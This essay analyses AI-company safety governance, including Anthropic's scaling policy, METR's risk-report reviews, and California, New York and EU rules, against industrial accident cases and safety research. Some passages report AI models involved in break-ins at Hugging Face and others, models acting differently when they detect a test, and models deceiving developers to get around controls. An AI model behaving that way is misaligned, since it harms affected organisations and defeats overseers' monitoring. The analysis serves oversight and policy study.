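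Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a specific employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for safety. The officer approves decisions about training and releasing models, reviews major contracts, makes sure safety work has enough resources, and receives reports that the company has broken its policy. Every three to six months, staff write a Risk Report, and the officer and the chief executive decide whether it is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two and no protection for the officer against dismissal.

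In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Someone who holds both jobs knows the models well and has the standing to get things changed, but is also responsible for the research that a halt would delay.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders will jointly control a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thought the trust looked more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

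The trust usually learns of a Risk Report's approval afterwards. It could replace directors who ignored a danger, but that would take much longer than refusing a release. The main exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models pose the same danger. The board and the trust must both approve that reasoning. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also highlights this safeguard. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers.

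### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed some delay. If a model needed stronger protection than the company could put in place immediately, Anthropic would promptly reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

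On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with two lists, one of what it plans to do by itself and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote about the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists differ widely in places. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that companies prevent even their chief executives from misusing it. Its own plan for that stage is to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble.

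Anthropic's reason was that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy still promises to delay in some cases. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will match their precautions before continuing. These promises closely resemble the race model described earlier, in which a leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The policy makes no firm promise for the most dangerous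 case in that model, a close race against a careless rival. In April Anthropic added that it might still pause in such cases, but it did not commit to doing so. Similarly, OpenAI's framework says it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risk was under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, which defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strong biological safeguards and its support for California's law when regulation was unpopular. These measures are good evidence of what Anthropic's present leaders will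 give up voluntarily. But a commitment matters most when leaders would rather not keep it, and the February rewrite made this one easier to set aside.

Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was also meant to increase transparency and accountability. In its new Risk Reports, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic can use these reports to tell the public that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. The company will also publish safety goals and grade itself against them, though it describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments".

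### What the laws require

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general can sue a company that violates its framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

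SB 53 makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives careful lawyers a reason to advise companies to promise less. Anthropic meets its obligations under the law through a compliance framework separate from its scaling policy. Calvin complained that this framework was weaker and had no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility.

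SB 53 might not have set a deadline for reporting the July attacks on Hugging Face and others. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably doubt whether a break-in that caused little economic damage fits any of these categories.

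New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. An earlier version would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature dropped that prohibition when they agreed on the final terms.

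The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show that they meet these duties by signing a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter sets out four kinds of responsibility. The board or one of its committees oversees the risk, executives and the managers below them are responsible for managing it, another executive supports and monitors their work, and an internal or external auditor checks the result. The monitoring executive must not also run research or product development, so a chief science officer could not fill that role.

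| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named responsible person | No required post; the company describes its own governance | No required post | An executive who does not run research or products |
| Board duty | Directors receive staff reports of danger at least quarterly | No specific duty | The board or a committee oversees the risk |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
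| Audit | Not required | Not required | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Bars retaliation against risk staff; requires an anonymous channel | General state labour law | EU whistleblower law; signatories promise not to retaliate |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

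Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, resembles the other two state laws but also requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits.

California's whistleblower rules would protect people like the two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring, if their job included assessing such risks and they had good reason to fear a catastrophe. The rules would not require executives to grant such a request. The protection covers only employees, so a worried tester at a contractor such as Irregular would need to rely on other laws.

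Neither California nor New York makes a company wait for permission to release a model. The European Commission has a much stronger power. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only after the model is on the market. Airliners and North Sea platforms, by contrast, can't start operating until a regulator agrees.

### Fines and revenues

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg figures that Mowshowitz cites. At that rate, it needs about eight minutes to bring in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for a single violation, and about 24 minutes to bring in New York's $3 million.

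The European maximum is much larger. At its third-quarter rate, the company would have annual revenue of about $67 billion, and 3% of that is $2 billion, slightly more than its adjusted operating profit for the quarter. For Google's parent, Alphabet, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, the maximum would be around $12 billion.

If the law required the $50 million safety check from the earlier example, a company that cared only about money would skip it even if a $1 million fine were certain. With a $2 billion fine, it would run the check if it thought the chance of paying was above 2.5%. This comparison somewhat overstates how much EU fines deter companies, because regulators seldom impose the maximum and companies can spend years contesting a fine. An American attorney general could also seek fines for several violations, though in California it would take fifty to match the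 cost of the check.

The state fines are therefore too small to change the incentive by themselves, but lawsuits may do more. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary safety standards already have legal force in the United States, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent considers what was reasonable and not only what was usual. Its example is a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Shavell's test for a precaution uses the same comparison.

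A court could treat a published safety framework as evidence of what a reasonable developer does, even when judging a developer that never signed it. Kierans and colleagues also expect good records to reduce a careful company's liability, which would give it a commercial reason to keep them. But this incentive depends on a victim being able to show that the company caused the harm, so it does little about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. The same records would also help people suing a careless company, so its lawyers might prefer to write less down.

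### What METR was able to check

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its main argument about misaligned models into eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report looks much like a safety case, except that no regulator has to accept it. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

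METR, the evaluation organisation that also investigated Anthropic's break-ins, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe had probably been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

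This endorsement is weaker than it first appears because it rests on what models can't do, and that argument becomes less convincing as models become more capable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 less than three weeks after the review.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outside access was clearly useful. But they had only the internal report, so they could not compare Anthropic's description of its monitoring with the underlying records. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. The reviewers reported that it did neither, and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review.

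An earlier review shows why the underlying data matters. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too broad to reveal much about the risk. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of later evidence, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

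On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. It also supplied computers and desks and gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, though it kept the right to remove confidential information, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

The first results came out on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The evidence behind their wider findings is mostly secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,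 saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is legitimate, and METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted. But readers can't check that evidence themselves, so they now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

Anthropic accepted these reviews voluntarily. Its policy requires an outside review if the trust asks for one. Otherwise, a review is required only if Anthropic has heavily redacted a Risk Report and has itself concluded that a model can automate AI research or has caused progress to double. In July it clarified that AI would not count if it merely kept progress steady by making up for a slowdown elsewhere. So unless the trust asks for a review, Anthropic largely decides when it must have one.

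Compulsory audits, like those Illinois will require, would remove that choice, but auditors need something definite to test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warned that AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Until somebody develops one, auditors can check whether a company followed its plan much more easily than whether the plan was any good. Anthropic already commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its plan, which by design does not cover results.

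METR also cannot hold back a model if it finds something alarming. It can publish its conclusion and hope that Anthropic's leaders, directors or trustees act on it. INPO was in a similar position at Peach Bottom until the NRC shut down the plant.

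## What the cases share, and whether it holds beyond famous accidents

Like METR, specialists in most of the older cases had no stop authority.

| Case | Where responsibility moved | Who could have stopped it | What paid off for leaders | Main remedy | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM ignition switch | To engineers, committees, dealers and drivers | Three vice presidents | Low costs, no delays | Safety vice president, more investigators, a regulator's order | Most of the order ran for three years; two duties have no end date |
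| NASA's shuttles | To engineers, who had to prove the danger | Shuttle managers | Flights on schedule | Headquarters safety office, later an independent technical authority | The first never worked as intended; the second kept its original form for about a year |
| Boeing 737 MAX | To Boeing staff who did the FAA's checks, and to pilots | Boeing and the FAA | Early delivery, no simulator training | A 2020 law protecting those staff | In force, but the FAA has alleged new pressure on them |
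| BP and Transocean | To site managers and contractors | Managers with cost targets | Lower costs, fewer minor injuries | Better control of major risks | BP had not properly applied it at Macondo |
| Piper Alpha | Between shifts and between platforms | Platform managers | Uninterrupted production | The safety case | Yes, since the 1990s |
| US Navy submarines | To shipyards with poor records | The Navy | Ships back at sea | SUBSAFE | Yes, since 1963, with a lapse in the 1980s |
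| US nuclear power | To operators with poor training | Plant owners and the NRC | New licences, steady output | INPO's inspections | Yes, since 1979, though it missed Davis-Besse |
| Microsoft | To customers | Security advisers, unless executives overruled them | New features | The 2002 halt and a compulsory development process | The process survived, but the priority faded |
| OpenAI | To safety teams and staff on call | Staff on call, executives | Releases on time | More monitoring, a 30-minute rule for severe alarms | Too early to tell |
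| Anthropic, Google and Meta | To a testing contractor | The companies and the contractor | Quick tests before release | Checks before every test | Too early to tell |

In most of these cases, the people who understood the hazard could not stop the work, because that decision belonged to people with a deadline or a budget to meet. Thiokol's engineers, GM's safety director and the two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring were all in this position. But GM's DeGiorgio and BP's refining executives had both the warnings and the power to act on them. In the Irregular tests, there was apparently no warning.

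Anyone who raised a concern usually had to prove the danger first, as engineers did before both shuttle accidents. SUBSAFE and the North Sea safety case reverse that burden by keeping the submarine or platform out of use until somebody produces evidence that it is safe. This can fail too, as it did with the Nimrod's safety case, if the people who prepare the evidence assume from the start that the system is safe.

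Remedies lasted longest when somebody outside the project had a reason to maintain them. The Navy is the only customer for its submarines, an offshore platform in British waters cannot operate until the regulator accepts its safety case, and an accident at one American nuclear plant would hurt every utility that owns a nuclear plant. Promises that depended on a company's own leaders did not last as well. Microsoft had to repeat its 2002 instruction to put security first in 2024, and OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Outside backing can also fail, since the pressure alleged at Boeing came after Congress had prohibited such pressure.

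### Warnings at companies that had no accident

Most of these cases became famous because something went wrong, which makes them poor evidence about causes. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 companies have ignored a safety warning, and every company has the same 1% chance of a disaster whether it ignored one or not. About ten companies will have disasters, and investigators will find that roughly nine of them had ignored a warning. They would naturally blame the ignored warnings, which in this example made no difference. They could discover the mistake only by checking the other 990 companies, most of which had also ignored a warning. Thiokol and NASA made a similar mistake when they compared only the flights with damaged seals.

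Hindsight causes a separate problem. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told the outcome judged it more likely than those who weren't. An investigator who knows that a switch killed people will likewise find the early complaints much clearer than they seemed to the engineers, who received them among many other complaints.

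Hindsight can't influence what people wrote before an accident. Eight days before the explosion, for example, Texas City staff wrote a business plan in which they predicted a death. But such documents don't solve the selection problem, because nobody has collected similar predictions from refineries that never exploded. A better test compares many companies, most of which never had a disaster.

### Profit forecasts, debt and injuries

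Investors can push a company's share price down sharply when it misses a profit forecast. eBay's fell 22% after it missed its forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by a penny. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether managers under this pressure take less care of their workers. They compared injury rates at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with rates at companies that missed or comfortably beat them, because companies that barely reach a forecast are more likely to have strained to do so. The sample contained 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), a repost of the researchers' own article.

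*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that injury rates were roughly 12% higher at companies that had narrowly met their earnings forecasts. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives a range of 5% to 15%. The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and cuts to discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. General bad management is a less likely explanation, because the comparison group included companies that had missed their forecasts.

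The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Shavell's argument predicts the last two results, since in both cases the company itself bears more of the cost of an injury.

A shortage of money seems to have a similar effect. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched 43,721 yearly workplace records from 2002 to 2009 with the finances of 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries were 5.6% higher the following year. Debt might be a symptom of some other trouble, so the paper also studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons largely unrelated to safety. In 2004 a temporary tax break let companies bring home foreign profits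 at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due at the time. Swings in the oil price changed the income of oil companies that also owned workplaces producing no oil.

For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut a company's injury rate by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil comparison rests on only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. Cohn and Wardlaw could not rule out that hidden differences between the groups explain the results, but those differences would have had to produce consistent results in three unrelated settings.

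Google and Anthropic are not short of cash, so a study of American metal mines may be more relevant to them. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially when world metal prices went up. Extra cash on its own reduced injuries, but higher prices also made it more expensive to stop work, and that effect was stronger. AI companies are in a similar boom. They can afford safety work but lose more by waiting for it.

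All three studies count workplace injuries, a statistic that looked good at Texas City before the explosion. They are good evidence that ordinary financial pressure reduces care at companies that weren't chosen for their disasters, but they can't show that it makes explosions or plane crashes more likely. The effects are also modest, since a 12% higher rate means about nine injuries instead of eight.

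### Random inspections and new owners

Inspections are easier to study, because a regulator can choose workplaces by lottery. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26%, with no sign of lost jobs or sales. The true fall in injury rates could plausibly be from 2% to 18%. The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as moderate. The inspections were random, but the researchers didn't have the list that the regulator had drawn from, so they had to assemble their own comparison group.

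The same researchers then studied a federal lottery covering 13,251 of the country's more hazardous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, narrowly missing the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter of those not chosen within three years, which would make the measured difference smaller. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Even on Arnold Ventures' lower estimate of 0.8 injuries per inspection, the regulator spent only about $4,250 per injury prevented.

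The sale of about half of America's nuclear reactors provided a test of whether the profit motive makes plants less safe. From the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold these reactors to companies that had to compete in wholesale electricity markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at these plants with the change at plants that remained under price regulation. Her measures included unplanned changes in power, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety appeared to improve at the plants that were sold, even though they generated more electricity.

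*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) reanalysed the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. *Comment* (Hausman, 2019) replied to these criticisms. The improvement is uncertain, but neither study found that the new owners made the plants less safe.

In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggested that the new owners took care because a plant earns nothing while it is shut. She warned that this incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. AI companies have less of this incentive, because a model can keep earning money while its monitoring is inadequate.

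### What a review of 33 studies can show

These comparisons test pressure and oversight, but not Vaughan's idea that people gradually come to accept breaking a rule as normal. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers have used that idea in dangerous industries. It covers 33 of the 147 papers found in four databases. Fourteen of the 33 concern healthcare, two aviation and one nuclear power. Recurring themes included production pressure, growing tolerance of risk and a lack of bad consequences.

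The review searched for papers that already used the term or a close equivalent, so it was almost certain to find the idea in every industry it covered. Thirteen of the 33 papers are conceptual articles, and most of the rest are case studies, interviews or analyses of incidents. Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the papers' quality, since the usual methods don't suit work of this kind, and they called their own framework preliminary. The review shows that people in many occupations recognise the process, but it can't show how common the process is or how often it ends in an accident.

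Some of the evidence Sedlar and colleagues describe comes from ordinary work. In an interview study of 28 people, experienced pilots had become used to flying in bad weather and took more risks than beginners. Sedlar and colleagues also describe a 2013 analysis by Dillon and others, who counted the anomalies NASA reported on its shuttle missions. The number fell as successful flights accumulated, and Dillon's team thought staff had stopped regarding some faults as anomalies. The number may also have fallen because engineers fixed some of the faults, but the analysis at least includes missions that landed safely.

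### Two papers that carry the lessons to AI

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026) argues that AI companies already have the four conditions that preceded Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes: production pressure, structural secrecy, false assurance from past success and weakening independent oversight. False assurance arises when a company releases a model without incident and treats this as evidence that both the model and its tests are sound. Oversight is weak because the companies write, run and enforce most of their own safety checks, as Boeing's employees did for the FAA.

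Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to have the authority to halt a release even if the managers responsible for shipping it object. They also recommend expanding a model's use only after someone has produced evidence that it is safe, which would reverse the burden of proof that Thiokol faced.

They acknowledge that they chose three disasters because the records were good, so they can show how the process works but not how often it leads to failure. They also concede that "consistency is not proof", because resignations and rewritten safety policies could equally mean that a company is learning. However, they overstate the review by Sedlar and colleagues when they cite it as consistent evidence from every industry examined.

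One way to tell whether a company is learning or drifting is to check whether its policies change after new safety information or after moves by competitors. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a risky model were both partly responses to competition, but OpenAI's 30-minute rule and Anthropic's new demands on contractors followed incidents. A fair test would cover every revision at every company, classified by people who don't know what happened just before each change.

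Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, borrow their title from Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model classifies things. They argue that a high score can't make a system safe, because safety also depends on the people, incentives and other technology around the model. They list six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn:

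- People underestimate risks.
- Incentives favour growth.
- Permanent haste uses up safety margins.
- Managers discourage bad news.
- Safe parts can combine into an unsafe system.
- Designers leave users and operators to take the blame.

Their example of the last lesson is a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed them. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works.

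Kroll and colleagues also describe a remedy that software companies already use. Engineers who keep an online service running agree with leadership on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A target of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Once the service has used up its budget, the company delays new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. This shows that a fast-moving software company can commit in advance to delaying a launch. The rule works partly because a company quickly loses customers during an outage, whereas a safety failure may do it very little harm.

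Like Barkett and colleagues, they draw most of their lessons from well-known failures, and they acknowledge that the absence of problems doesn't prove a system is safe. Some of their details are wrong or too broad. They treat the submarine Scorpion as covered by SUBSAFE, although it had no certificate. They also describe safety reviews in AI as lacking veto power, but OpenAI's committee of directors can halt a release. A larger limitation is that they reject the question of whether AI could itself cause a catastrophe. After the break-ins of 2026, that question is hard to separate from the organisational questions they care about.

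### Whether some accidents are inevitable

All these remedies rely on better organisation to prevent accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however well they are organised. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee or follow. In a tightly coupled one, trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Operators need freedom to handle surprises, but tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully satisfy both needs. Extra safety equipment can make things worse. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites an example from Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, where conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion.

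Other researchers studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. Their staff train constantly, often in simulators, keep backups for important equipment, and treat small faults as warnings. People on the spot make many decisions, but leaders set the priorities and procedures they share. The researchers saw this combination as a solution to Perrow's dilemma.

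The selection problem affects both sides, because Perrow began with accidents and his opponents began with organisations that had avoided them. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, because a plant with a clean record may not have had an accident yet.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two views by considering time. A reliable organisation can gradually drift from its written procedures, then face a sudden demand that it is no longer prepared to meet. Shrivastava's team also pointed out that an inevitable accident may not matter if it is far enough in the future. A plant with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year has about a 26% chance of at least one over thirty years. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance is about 0.3%, and the plant will probably close first.

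Leveson, whose safety engineering Kroll and colleagues follow, argues that extra controls help if engineers derive them from a model of the whole system and keep that model up to date. Removing the hazard is better still, because it makes the system simpler as well as safer. In AI testing, for example, a network with no internet connection has fewer ways to fail than a connected one monitored by software.

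Most of the accidents in the table were comprehensible, unlike the kind Perrow described. Engineers had seen burned O-rings before Challenger and had felt how easily the Cobalt's ignition key turned. Perrow's theory may fit AI better in future, if companies run thousands of agents that affect one another faster than people can follow.

### How AI differs

Boeing had been building 737s for five decades before the MAX, while OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021. Their AI models change within months, sometimes in ways that surprise the people who trained them. A clean record for one model is therefore weaker evidence about the next than 24 successful shuttle flights were about the twenty-fifth. But frequent releases give companies more chances to correct their procedures, provided that the early mistakes are small.

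Safety standards for AI are also unsettled. At NASA, a burned O-ring was a visible departure from the design, but AI companies write many of their own rules and can revise them. Barkett and colleagues warn that a practice that would look deviant under a mature standard may become the standard. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI companies with NASA, which requires the chance of killing the crew on a rocket launch to be no more than 1 in 270. AI companies have no such numerical limit, and that is a real difference. But the companion argues against building superintelligence at all, and its claim that AI companies are not even mildly cautious goes too far, given the training that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026.

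There are also few past AI accidents to learn from, and very few AI companies to compare. Caskey and Ozel needed 868 companies to detect a 12% difference in injuries, and nobody can repeat their study with a handful of frontier AI companies. Near misses could provide some of the missing evidence, and Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault system for reporting them, like the one in American aviation. Software companies' records also make past failures easier to investigate. Anthropic could search its old transcripts for other break-ins, whereas GM's investigators had to take switches apart.

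The biggest difference is that an AI agent can act on its own. An AI model may also behave differently when it sees signs that it is in a test, which submarine steel can't do. In Anthropic's incidents, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, so the company can't assume that good conduct in a simulation will carry over to real systems. Agents can also do damage quickly, which leaves much less time for a committee to meet. GM announced its first recall seven weeks after the ignition switch came before its three vice presidents, whereas OpenAI's rule for severe alarms allows 30 minutes.
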